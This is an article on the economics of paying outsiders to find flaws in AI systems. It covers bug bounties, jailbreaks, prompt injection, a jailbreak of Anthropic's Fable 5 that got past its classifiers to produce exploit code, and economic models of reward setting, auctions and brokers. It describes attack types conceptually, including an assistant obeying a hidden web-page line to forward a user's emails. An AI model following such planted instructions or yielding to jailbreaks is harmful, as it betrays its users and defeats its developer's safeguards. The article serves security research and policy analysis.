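# The economics of paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems

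## What AI companies pay outsiders to find

AI companies pay people outside their staff to attack their systems and report what works. They took the practice from the software industry, where a company offers a standing cash reward, called a bug bounty, to outsiders who report flaws in its products. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a system that someone can use to cause harm or get around its protections, such as a mistake in a chat service that lets one customer read another's conversations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its first bounty in 2023 with Bugcrowd, a firm that runs such programmes for other companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a competing platform, HackerOne.

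AI companies pay outsiders to find ordinary security flaws in their log-in pages, servers and customer accounts, as other firms do. They also pay for flaws specific to AI models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, someone might reword a request for ransomware until the model writes it. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets past a model's protections across many different forbidden requests, such as every question on a long list of dangerous biology questions. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Someone else plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant might obey a line hidden in the page and forward the user's emails to a stranger.

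Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI has an outside security firm, SpecterOps, simulate real attacks on its corporate network and cloud systems. Triage means checking incoming reports to see which are real, new and serious. When a researcher claimed in 2026 to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5, the company reviewed his examples. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources.

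### From a report to a fix

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what happened to one report. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, behind classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

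Anthropic triaged the jailbreak by how much it gave an attacker that he could not get elsewhere. It ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unlocked requests in what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. This was Anthropic's assessment of its own product, though it says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

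Payment would normally come next, but Amazon was Anthropic's partner, not a bounty hunter, and Anthropic's account mentions no money. Anthropic does pay bounties for reproducible reports of ordinary software flaws. The company acknowledges a report within three business days and tries to reproduce the flaw from the steps in it. If two people report the same flaw, only the first earns the reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty.

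Anthropic trained a new classifier to fix the Amazon jailbreak, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests by mistake (false positives), and Anthropic says these occur during routine coding and debugging.

Afterwards Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, to give companies and governments a common basis for triage. It scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. If the score for the gain over existing tools is zero, scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious,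 but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore lose its value without anybody fixing it, because other tools catch up, so a researcher who holds one back may find it worth less later.

### Ways of buying

In a public bounty, anyone may search for flaws, and the company pays searchers only for results. The searchers bear the whole risk of finding nothing, although the company also pays staff to read both good and bad reports.

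In an invite-only bounty, researchers still risk working for nothing, but the company controls who takes part. OpenAI (2026) buys universal jailbreaks in biology this way. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy matters more here than in most software programmes because a working method would be dangerous in itself. Someone who works for a month and finds no universal jailbreak earns nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to make a smaller award for a partial success. Invited researchers can also test safeguards before they are deployed, as participants in Anthropic's programme did in 2024.

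In a prize contest, the organiser announces a pot of money and a closing date, and pays the best entries. Each entrant risks finding a real flaw but losing to someone who found something better. The organiser shares the risk if it has promised to pay out the whole pot, because it may end up paying for weak findings. OpenAI has borrowed a little from this format for its security bounty, running short campaigns that cover newly launched features and have their own bonus pools.

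In contracted testing, the company bears the risk because it typically pays for the testers' time whether or not they find anything. SpecterOps's work for OpenAI is one example. The arrangement with the security firm Cathedral that OpenAI announced in November 2026 is probably another. Cathedral's researchers work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's own models to challenge the company's defences.

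A finder can also sell a flaw to a broker, a firm that resells flaws or sells information about them. The finder still bears the risk of finding nothing, but the broker takes on the risk that nobody will want the flaw or that the developer will fix it before it sells. The closest thing to an openly operating broker for AI flaws is 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data leaks in other companies' models, and helps organisations find and reduce such risks.

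### What the buyers pay

OpenAI's rewards have changed the most. The top reward in its security bounty rose from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in March 2025. The company raised its rewards again in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The base reward for an exceptional critical finding stayed at up to $100,000, but bonuses for well-made reports and for loyalty can now bring the total to $172,000. Rewards below the top level rose more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupling on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000.

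In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, described which model flaws Google accepts reports of. It found no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

| Buyer and programme | What it buys | Top reward | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
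| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection, harmful actions by AI agents, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | May 2025 |
| Google, abuse | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, model theft; no jailbreaks | No amount in the Future of Life Institute's comparison | July 2025 |
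| 0DIN | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, leaks of training data | Depends on severity and impact | June 2026 |

Anthropic offered the $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which asked for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. In mid-2026 it opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. In its announcements of that programme, Anthropic promises to review researchers' submissions but doesn't mention a reward.

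Top rewards are a poor guide to what a searcher can expect to earn. In spring 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. That was about 1/170 of the maximum reward at the time. The safety bounty, then a few days old, had paid an average of $500 for two findings.

### How flaws in models differ from flaws in software

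A typical software exploit works every time under the right conditions, whereas an attack on a model works only some of the time. OpenAI (2026) therefore accepts a prompt injection into its safety bounty only if it succeeds in at least half of attempts. An attack that just meets this standard has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so a triager who stops after three tries will sometimes reject a real flaw. Attacks that succeed less often can still matter because attackers can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% when p = 1% and n = 100. Real tries are not independent, and a company may well ban the account before the hundredth, but a protection that stops 99% of attempts clearly hasn't eliminated the flaw. In Fable 5's case, Anthropic says that what gets through is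 too limited to help an attacker. A single prompt injection can also reach many assistants. A planted page that hijacks 5% of the assistants that read it would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold but would still hijack 500 out of 10,000.

Flaws in AI models also often can't be fixed by changing a single line of code. A programmer who finds the faulty check in a log-in page can correct it and leave the rest of the page alone. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned across its whole training, so the developer retrains the model or, as with Fable 5, a classifier around it. The retrained model or classifier then catches some harmless requests too. Anthropic's draft scale lets a reviewer raise a jailbreak's severity when no near-term remedy exists, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree,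 because some software flaws also need broader fixes. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a more general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and it warned researchers that it would probably close reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them.

AI companies can fix hosted models faster than developers can fix software installed on users' own machines. A hosted model runs on machines that its developer controls, so one change reaches every user at once. Web services have the same advantage. With installed software, each user has to install the patch, and attackers can keep exploiting those who don't. Makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or update the copies. Mistakes in a change to a hosted model spread just as quickly. When Anthropic's new classifier went live, its false positives affected all of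 Fable 5's users at once.

Finally, one attack may work on several companies' models. 0DIN's business partly depends on this. It keeps attacks that have worked before and tries them on each new model, and its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that it had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the model's return. Similarly, a flaw in a shared software component can affect many products, as Log4Shell did. A company that pays for a widely effective attack learns something its competitors could also use, but it pays only what the finding is worth to itself. If every buyer does this, rewards for such attacks will tend to be too low.

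### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI said in 2023 that it kept model safety issues out of its first bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It added that investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the statement and noted that researchers were to report safety issues through a separate form.

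In March 2026 OpenAI partly reversed its position by opening a public bounty for safety issues. It now pays for prompt injections that hijack its agents, for agents that carry out forbidden actions on its website at scale, and for outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, even where these don't count as security vulnerabilities. But it kept most of its old test for findings outside the listed categories. These may earn a reward if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to the 2023 wording. Jailbreaks, the clearest example of a problem without a discrete fix, remain outside the public programme. OpenAI buys some of them privately, for chosen kinds of harm such as biology, and pays far more than the public safety bounty's launch maximum of $7,500.

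OpenAI therefore now believes that paying for at least some safety findings is useful. Whether it and the other companies are right depends on how many flaws they find by paying outsiders, which flaws those are, and whether the companies then release safer systems than they otherwise would. It also depends on whom the resulting protections burden. For example, Fable 5's new classifier began to block more of programmers' harmless requests.

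## How a reward changes who searches and who reports

A company that offers a reward hopes to attract people who otherwise wouldn't have searched for flaws. The reward may also persuade people who were already searching, and would have misused what they found, to report it instead. Zhou and Hui (2026) model both effects mathematically in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*. They and the economists who built rival models were writing about software, so applying their results to AI requires a separate argument.

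### A race for one flaw

The model has one company, whose system contains one flaw, and many outsiders. Zhou and Hui call the outsiders hackers, whether or not they mean harm. The company first announces a reward or decides not to offer one. Then the company and the hackers choose how hard to search, without seeing each other's choices, and the first to find the flaw wins. If the company wins, or if the winning hacker reports the flaw, the company fixes it at once and at no cost. If the winning hacker misuses the flaw, the company suffers a loss.

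Each searcher's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort:

chance of finding the flaw first = own effort ÷ (difficulty + company's effort + all hackers' efforts)

The difficulty term allows for the possibility that nobody finds the flaw, which becomes more likely as the term grows. Economists use the same formula to model patent races and wars.

All hackers search equally well and differ only in v, the amount that misusing the flaw would be worth to them. A hacker who has found the flaw can report it for the reward, r, or misuse it for v, so he reports it only if r is at least v. His v also affects whether he searches. If X is the denominator of the fraction and c is what a unit of effort costs a hacker, his best effort without a reward is X(1 − cX/v). This falls to zero when v falls to cX, so hackers who would gain little from misuse don't search.

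A reward therefore divides hackers into three groups, which Zhou and Hui call cooperative, "coopetitive" and competitive. Cooperative hackers have a low v and start searching because of the reward. Coopetitive hackers have a middling v and would have attacked the company, but now report to it instead. Competitive hackers have a v above the reward and attack anyway.

The company gains in two ways. When a persuadable hacker finds the flaw, the company pays a reward instead of suffering an attack. Someone working for the reward may also find the flaw before the determined attackers do. Zhou and Hui call the first effect attack diversion and the second protection delegation.

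Suppose that misuse would cost a company $1,000,000, the difficulty is 2, and the company's effort is 4. One determined attacker and three persuadable hackers each put in an effort of 1. The four hackers' combined chance of success is their total effort, 4, divided by the sum of the difficulty and everyone's effort, 10. This gives them a 40% chance, so the expected loss is $400,000.

The company now offers $50,000, which is just enough to get the three persuadable hackers to report the flaw. The reward also attracts four newcomers, each with an effort of 1, so the denominator rises to 14. The determined attacker's chance is 1 in 14, which gives an expected loss of about $71,000. The seven people who would report the flaw have a 7 in 14 chance, so the company expects to pay $25,000 in rewards. Its total expected cost is about $96,000.

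Most of that saving comes from attack diversion. If the reward had persuaded the three hackers to report and attracted nobody else, the total would have been $115,000. The newcomers save the company only about $19,000 more, because they cut the expected damage by $29,000 but add $10,000 to the expected reward.

### What happens when everyone adjusts

The example holds efforts fixed, but a reward gives people, including the company, reason to change them. Before the reward, a fifth unit of company effort would have cut the expected loss by about $36,000. Afterwards it would save about $6,400, because most of the hackers who might win are now harmless and because more people are searching. If a unit of effort costs the company $40,000, its best choice before the reward was four units. With the reward, its best choice is to stop searching, provided the hackers' efforts don't change. The expected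 loss and reward then total $135,000, and the determined attacker has a 1 in 10 chance, the same as before the reward.

That is an extreme case. Zhou and Hui expect companies to go on searching, since every flaw a company finds itself is a reward it doesn't have to pay. But a company that cuts back its search does help determined attackers. In the example, four newcomers offset this by replacing the four units of effort that the company withdraws, so the attacker faces as much competition as before. With fewer newcomers, he would face less competition and have more reason to try harder.

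The effect is small in Zhou and Hui's example. Misuse is worth 210,000 to each of two determined attackers and 150,000 to each of twenty persuadable hackers. The company would lose 210,000 from misuse, a unit of effort costs everyone 10, and the reward is 150,000. If no newcomers join, the company cuts its effort by about a sixth and each determined attacker searches about 0.3% harder. Eight newcomers cancel that increase, and with more than eight, the attackers search less than they would without the reward. Even with no newcomers, the chance of misuse falls from 71% to 58%.

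Zhou and Hui prove that in their model a bounty always lowers the chance of misuse, whatever the attackers do in response. Their real-world evidence is much weaker. Large breaches at companies with bounties fell from nine in 2019 to eight during the COVID-19 outbreak, while those at companies without bounties rose from 71 to 97. Companies that run bounties differ from others in many ways, and a change from nine to eight could easily be luck.

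### Why a bigger crowd can be a worse deal

More entrants usually help the organiser of a crowdsourcing contest, but they can make a bounty worse for the company because it offers the same reward to everyone, including people who were never a threat.

If the same company faces the same three persuadable hackers but no determined attacker, and the damage is only $60,000, its expected loss without a reward is $20,000. A $50,000 reward costs the company about $16,700 on average if only those three pursue it, so it is worth offering. If four newcomers pursue it too, the expected cost rises to about $26,900, and the company would be better off without a reward. With no attacker to beat, the newcomers just collect money for a flaw that the company might have found itself or that nobody would have found.

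In general, Zhou and Hui find that a bounty pays if the company is bad enough at finding flaws compared with the hackers, or if persuadable attackers make up enough of the crowd. The crowd is certain to contain enough of them if

n × loss ≥ N × v

where n is the number of would-be attackers with a given v, and N is the number of people with that v or a lower one. Roughly speaking, the left side is the threat that the reward removes and the right side is the claims that it invites. In the first example that is $3,000,000 against $350,000. In the second, with the newcomers, it is $180,000 against $350,000.

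The inequality has no term for skill at searching. A company with an excellent security team can still profit from a bounty, because it is buying off attackers rather than hiring help. For the same reason, Zhou and Hui expect bounties to stay useful to companies that can search for flaws with AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos.

Zhou and Hui also use this result to explain why Oracle has criticised bounties while Google and Meta run large ones. Oracle sells specialised business software, so the people able to attack it are probably few and expensive to win over. Google's and Meta's products are open to everyone, and many casual hackers look for flaws in them without any reward. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to the companies' known choices rather than testing it. If it is right, popular chatbots look more like Google's products than Oracle's, since many people try to jailbreak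 them without pay.

### Why rewards may be too low

Because a company offers everyone the same reward, it may also choose not to win over an attacker who would accept much less than the damage he could do. In the $1,000,000 example, suppose the determined attacker would report the flaw for $300,000. If the company offered that much, all eight outsiders would report, and the expected cost would be 8/14 of $300,000, or about $171,000. That is far more than the $96,000 it expects to lose by letting him attack. If it could offer $300,000 to him alone and $50,000 to everyone else, the expected cost would be only about $46,000. If it must offer everyone the same reward, it should offer no more than about $169,000.

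According to Zhou and Hui, Uber paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the highest reward in its public bounty was $10,000.

Companies can partly avoid this problem by paying different people different amounts. Zhou and Hui give the example of Apple, which pays at most half of the maximum reward for a basic demonstration of a flaw and reserves higher rewards for working exploits. OpenAI offers its large reward for biology jailbreaks only to vetted applicants. But anyone willing to misuse a biology jailbreak is unlikely to apply under their own name, so vetting probably excludes some of the people whom a high reward might otherwise persuade to report what they find.

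In Zhou and Hui's model, the best reward can rise or fall as more newcomers join. While there are few newcomers, a company often does best to offer just enough to win over the persuadable hackers. If the company is better at searching than the hackers, it should keep the reward at that price until there are too many newcomers, then drop it to zero. If the company is worse at searching and the price is high, it should at some point stop trying to win over these hackers and cut the reward. It should raise the reward again once the crowd is large enough to be useful, but never to the old level. The best reward eventually rises with the crowd, as in an ordinary contest, only when the price is lower. More damage, more determined attackers or a less capable company never lowers the best reward.

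### What would be best for society

A reward moves money from a company to a hacker, so society loses only from the damage and the effort everyone spends searching, not from the payment. In the example, a $300,000 reward would eliminate an expected $71,000 of damage, but the company would refuse to offer it because its own costs would rise by $75,000. Society would still gain if the higher reward didn't prompt too much extra searching. Zhou and Hui prove that a company never offers more than the socially best reward and may offer less.

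A company searches for flaws partly to avoid paying rewards, but avoiding them saves society nothing. It also ignores the effort that hackers spend, so a company that finds flaws easily may leave too much of the work to hackers who need more effort to do it. On balance, companies search too little if they are good at it and too much if they are bad at it.

Governments could respond by fining companies for breaches or by subsidising rewards. Both policies raise rewards, but a fine makes a company search more for flaws, while a subsidy makes it search less.

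| Company | Own search | Effect of a breach penalty | Effect of a reward subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches cheaply | Too little | Higher reward, more search: both help | Higher reward, but even less search |
| Searches expensively | Too much | Higher reward, but even more wasted search | Higher reward, less search: both help |

Each policy can therefore do good where the other would do harm, and Zhou and Hui recommend combining them and adjusting the mix to each company. This would be difficult for a regulator, who would have to know how good each company is at finding its own flaws. In Europe a bounty can reduce the fine for a data breach, but Zhou and Hui warn that leniency towards a capable company may leave society worse off.

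In their model the company bears the entire loss from an attack, which doesn't fit some AI flaws. If a jailbroken model helps someone poison strangers, the strangers suffer most of the harm. The developer then loses less than society does, which is another reason for the reward it offers to be too low, and the case for penalties is stronger than it appears from the table.

### Experts, amateurs and reputation

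*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) also models a race between honest and malicious hackers, but nobody in the model changes sides. A reward makes honest hackers search harder (protection delegation) but doesn't lead malicious ones to report flaws instead of attacking (attack diversion). A bounty also keeps honest experts from publishing a flaw before the company has a fix, as they might without one. Its rules forbid this, and the model assumes that participants obey them.

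In one model, honest hackers are either experts, who can find severe flaws, or non-experts, who can find only minor ones. Attackers look only for severe flaws. The company sets a separate reward for each kind of flaw, and if the reward for severe flaws is high enough, experts ignore the minor ones. A crowd of newcomers is less of a problem here than in Zhou and Hui's model, where every newcomer searches as well as the attackers do. If most newcomers are non-experts, the company can raise its reward for severe flaws without having to pay it to many of them.

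When experts and attackers search at the same cost, the best reward for a severe flaw is half of (the company's loss from an attack + the attacker's gain − the value of the recognition an expert earns by reporting), minus a term that grows with the number of experts. The best reward therefore rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar attackers gain and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of recognition. A company can save cash by crediting finders publicly, although a credible system of recognition also costs something to run.

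Gal-Or and colleagues also work out how many experts a company should invite to a private bounty. The number is always smaller than the number of attackers. Their formula gives roughly half as many experts as attackers, about 5 for 10 and 50 for 100. Each additional expert lowers the others' chances of winning, so they search less. No company knows how many attackers it faces, so none can apply the ratio literally, but the reasoning favours small private programmes like OpenAI's over inviting everyone who is qualified.

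In the main model of Gal-Or and colleagues, a bounty raises the company's profit as long as the best reward is above zero and both sides have some chance of winning. The same experts look for severe flaws with or without a bounty, so a reward makes them search harder but brings in no extra claimants. Zhou and Hui are less optimistic because the newcomers in their model can cost the company more than they save it. Neither model includes a fixed cost of running a bounty, though Gal-Or and colleagues accept that this cost would put some companies off.

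Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar (2025), in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?*, assume that a company has a bounty and ask what it should pay. They agree with Zhou and Hui that more researchers, or better ones, need not mean a higher reward or a lower total cost. They also find that rewards and the difficulty of fixing flaws are substitutes, so a company should offer less when its flaws are harder to fix. OpenAI's original decision not to pay for model safety issues fits this well, because the company said such issues were hard to fix directly. Its later offer of $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak fits less well, unless the potential damage is large enough to outweigh the difficulty of the fix.

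### Legal protection and worthless reports

Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. This encourages honest searchers. According to Zhou and Hui, it can also let a company pay smaller rewards, because it protects hackers who report a flaw but not those who misuse it. But an attacker may claim he was only testing. If the promise protects attackers nearly as well as honest searchers, it encourages both, and the company may end up worse off. The company should therefore make the two easy to tell apart. Amazon, for example, has participants create accounts and include the details in their test traffic. OpenAI's vetting of biology applicants should have a similar effect.

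In Zhang and colleagues' model, too, more legal protection could either raise or lower the cost of a bounty, depending partly on how much the company would lose if information about a flaw leaked out of the programme.

Bounties also attract duplicate and invalid reports, which take the company time to sort. The company can penalise people who send them, for instance by lowering their reputation scores, or it can get faster at sorting. Zhou and Hui find that penalties may backfire because finders spend time checking their reports instead of searching for flaws. Penalties hurt a company most if it relies on outsiders' skill and either gets few bad reports or can process them cheaply. Faster sorting helps any company if the tools aren't too expensive.

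Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, reach a similar conclusion by adding triage costs and a cost of taking part to the model of Gal-Or and colleagues. The cost of taking part represents the deposits and compulsory demonstrations that bounty platforms introduced against floods of AI-written reports. Attackers never use the platform, so only honest searchers bear this cost. In the main numerical example, a stricter rule shrinks the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage is free, the company's expected costs rise by 9%, because attackers win more often. If triage is expensive enough, the savings on triage outweigh the extra damage. However, a company that can adjust its reward never gains from the stricter rule in this example, since it could have reduced the number of experts by paying less.

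Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that this model has no worthless reports. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is to deter spam without deterring real researchers. The result is a good reason to worry about rules that keep experts away, but a company can't tell from it whether a particular rule is worth having.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Zhou and Hui model a company with one flaw, but an AI model may have many jailbreaks, and nobody knows how many. Protection delegation works only if the reported flaw is the one an attacker would have used. If a model has 100 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, fixing one has only a 1% chance of stopping an attacker who would have found one at random. Software has a milder version of this problem. Oyama and colleagues cite research suggesting that honest hackers and attackers often look for different flaws.

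*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) comes closer to the situation in AI. It models a system with many possible flaws, each with its own probability of existing, and can be extended to researchers who are good at finding different ones. But it treats the flaws as independent, and jailbreaks probably aren't. A developer that retrains a classifier on one reported jailbreak may block many similar ones. A report can therefore be worth much less than in the one-flaw model if the fix is narrow, or more if the fix is broad.

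The change to many flaws weakens attack diversion less, because someone who takes a reward instead of attacking is still one fewer attacker, however many flaws remain. But with many flaws, that person could also report one and misuse another, which isn't possible in Zhou and Hui's model.

The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. Gal-Or and colleagues defend it for software, arguing that an attack usually alerts the company, which then closes the hole to everyone else. But misusing a jailbreak may take only a few private conversations, which the developer may not notice, and any number of people can use the same jailbreak at once. In the economic models, a report that arrives after an attacker has found the jailbreak is worth nothing, but in practice it could be worth a lot because it lets the developer end ongoing misuse. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models,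 so v may include a finder's potential gains from all of them, or from selling to other buyers, while r comes from a single company.

Fixes for AI models, such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, cost money and don't prevent all the damage from an attack. In Zhou and Hui's model, a company would pay up to its full loss from an attack for a report. Suppose the loss is $1,000,000, and a fix costs $400,000 in engineering and annoyed customers and prevents 90% of the damage. Then the report is worth at most $500,000. This lower maximum matters in practice only if the original maximum was close to what finders were asking, which it probably wasn't for a flaw that could do very serious harm.

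The remaining assumption is that money changes what finders do. Past increases in software rewards give some reason to doubt this. Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) reports that most of the new participants found few flaws or none. Many people who jailbreak AI models do it for fun or for the attention they get from posting the results. Zhou and Hui count irresponsible disclosure as misuse, so attention can be part of v, and a finder who accepts a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement has to give up that attention. The agreement also removes the public credit that, in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, lets a company pay less. Secret programmes should therefore have to pay more than public ones for equally difficult work.

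Some attackers would not report a flaw for any reward a company could afford. Someone set on making a biological weapon is unlikely to hand over a working jailbreak for $50,000, and most people who would take the money were never going to make such a weapon. Attack diversion can do little about that danger, even if it works well on bored or fame-seeking users of a public chatbot. If OpenAI's biology bounty reduces the danger, it will mostly do so through protection delegation. For that to work, either the invited researchers must find the jailbreaks an attacker would have found, or the fixes must block more than the reported jailbreaks.

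## Brokers, auctions and rival buyers of flaws

In Zhou and Hui's model, a hacker who thinks the reward is too low can make money from the flaw elsewhere, for instance by selling it. A company setting a reward would therefore want to know what other buyers pay. But flaws are awkward to trade, so their prices are hard to discover and interpret correctly.

### Why a flaw is hard to sell

Suppose a researcher offers a company a jailbreak for $20,000. The company has to see the jailbreak to tell whether it works and whether its own staff already know about it. But once the researcher has shown it, the company has what it wanted and no longer needs to pay. The company runs a risk too, because the researcher keeps a copy and can sell it again.

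Haggling is also risky for the seller. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, by a researcher who tried to sell two exploits for unpublished flaws, explains that such information is valuable only while few people have it, so its value can fall from very high to almost nothing the moment a rival publishes the same flaw. One of the researcher's attempts partly succeeded and the other failed.

Buyers and sellers often distrust each other. Emails from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software, showed deep distrust between the company and the people offering it exploits, according to an analysis that Loeb (2016) describes. Loeb suspects that fear of being cheated keeps many criminals from selling exploits at all.

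Buyers and sellers also can't look up a going rate. Mark Dowd, who has sold exploits professionally, told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that each flaw, unlike a burger, has its own properties, and that its appeal depends on what the customer is trying to do. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, call the lack of clear reference prices a continuing problem.

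Bounty platforms ease some of these difficulties. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) studies their role. A company that reads reports and refuses to pay will soon get a bad reputation among the platform's researchers, so a finder can show a flaw first and expect payment afterwards. The platform charges for this. In 2018, HackerOne took 20% of the rewards that companies offered, according to Ruohonen and Allodi.

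### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

A software company that doesn't know how much to pay for a flaw can offer a small reward and raise it steadily until somebody reports one. The reward then drops back to its starting level and begins to rise again. Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed this scheme in 2002. A trusted third party checks the reports and pays the finders, so the company can't read a report and then falsely claim that it already knew about the flaw. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes the scheme and suggests improvements.

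For example, an AI developer might offer $10,000 for a jailbreak, add $1,000 a day until someone reports one, and then start again at $10,000. Testers who report jailbreaks on days 5, 8, 12 and 20 receive $15,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $18,000. If nobody reports another for 40 days, the reward reaches $50,000 on day 60. By then the developer has spent $60,000, which is $10,000 for each of the four jailbreaks plus $1,000 for each of the first 20 days. The scheme is easy to budget for because only the number of reports is uncertain.

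Each day a tester waits to claim the reward, it grows by $1,000, but she loses all of it if someone else reports the same jailbreak first. If she thinks the chance of that is 5% a day, she should wait until the reward reaches about $20,000 ($1,000 ÷ 0.05). If she thinks it is 1%, she should wait until it reaches about $100,000. A report of a different jailbreak would also reset the reward, which is another reason to hurry. The scheme therefore works best when testers tend to find the same flaws, because they risk less by waiting if a model has so many jailbreaks that two people rarely find the same one.

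Ozment points out that this is a Dutch auction in reverse. The price starts low and rises until a seller accepts it, rather than starting high and falling until a buyer does. He prefers this to sealed bids because an offer is always open. Someone who comes across a flaw on the black market can hand it in without waiting for the next round of bidding.

He also recommends several changes. A high first reward would attract testers, who have to spend time learning the product before they can find anything. The company should promise to keep the auction open for a minimum period or until it has paid out a minimum sum, and the third party should hold the money. The number of testers should be kept secret so that they can't easily agree to hold out for a higher price.

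Ozment thinks Schechter dismissed the problem of resale too readily. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the flaw to criminals before the company fixes it. Ozment suggests that the company withhold part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the fix is out. This would work less well for jailbreaks, because their misuse is harder to notice. Ozment also feared that people would pose as software testers to get free copies of an unreleased product, but hosted models mostly avoid this problem because the developer can close a tester's account.

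### What an unclaimed $50,000 proves

Schechter wanted the reward to measure security as well as buy flaws. He argued that if nobody claims a $50,000 reward, breaking the product must cost more than $50,000. Customers could then safely use it to protect information worth up to that much, since a criminal who cared only about money would rather earn $50,000 legally than illegally. But the limit applies to all customers together, so for a chatbot with a million users it comes to five cents each. Ozment accepts that a popular product will protect information worth far more than its reward, and sees the figure mainly as a way to compare products.

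In the example, the unclaimed $50,000 shows that nobody who knew about the offer and was eligible for it had a jailbreak they would rather sell that day than keep. A working jailbreak was therefore unlikely to be circulating among hobbyists, since most of them would have wanted the money.

An unclaimed reward doesn't show that no tester has a jailbreak, since a tester who sees only a 1% daily risk of losing it would still be waiting. It also doesn't show that anyone has searched hard. A tester who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 will spend at most $5,000 worth of time trying. If testers overestimate the model's defences, they may not try at all, and a weak model will look strong. An unclaimed reward is also not evidence about people who have a better offer, or who want to do harm and don't care about the money.

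If nobody claimed OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the reward doesn't rise and only people OpenAI has accepted can claim it. An outsider would need to know how many people took part and how many hours they spent.

A claimed reward is stronger evidence than an unclaimed one. When a tester accepts $18,000 for a jailbreak, she proves that the model had one and that $18,000 was enough to buy it. Schechter saw that a company could use such evidence against a competitor. In Ozment's example, a company whose own $250 reward is unclaimed pays a third party to buy a flaw in its rival's product for $100, then advertises the difference in price.

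### Derivatives, insurance and brokers

Rainer Böhme's *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006) compares four kinds of market: bounties, exploit derivatives, insurance and brokers.

An exploit derivative is a contract whose payout depends on a security event. It might pay $100 if somebody publicly demonstrates a universal jailbreak of a certain model by the end of March. If the contract trades at $30, traders think the chance is roughly 30%. Unlike an unclaimed reward, this price can respond at once to news of a new classifier or attack. Someone who has a jailbreak can also profit without first showing it to a buyer, by buying contracts cheaply and then demonstrating it. But this rewards them for revealing the jailbreak publicly, perhaps before the developer has a fix. Schwalb argues in *Exploit Derivatives & National Security* that such a market could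 help predict and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, but that participants in a pilot would first need legal protection.

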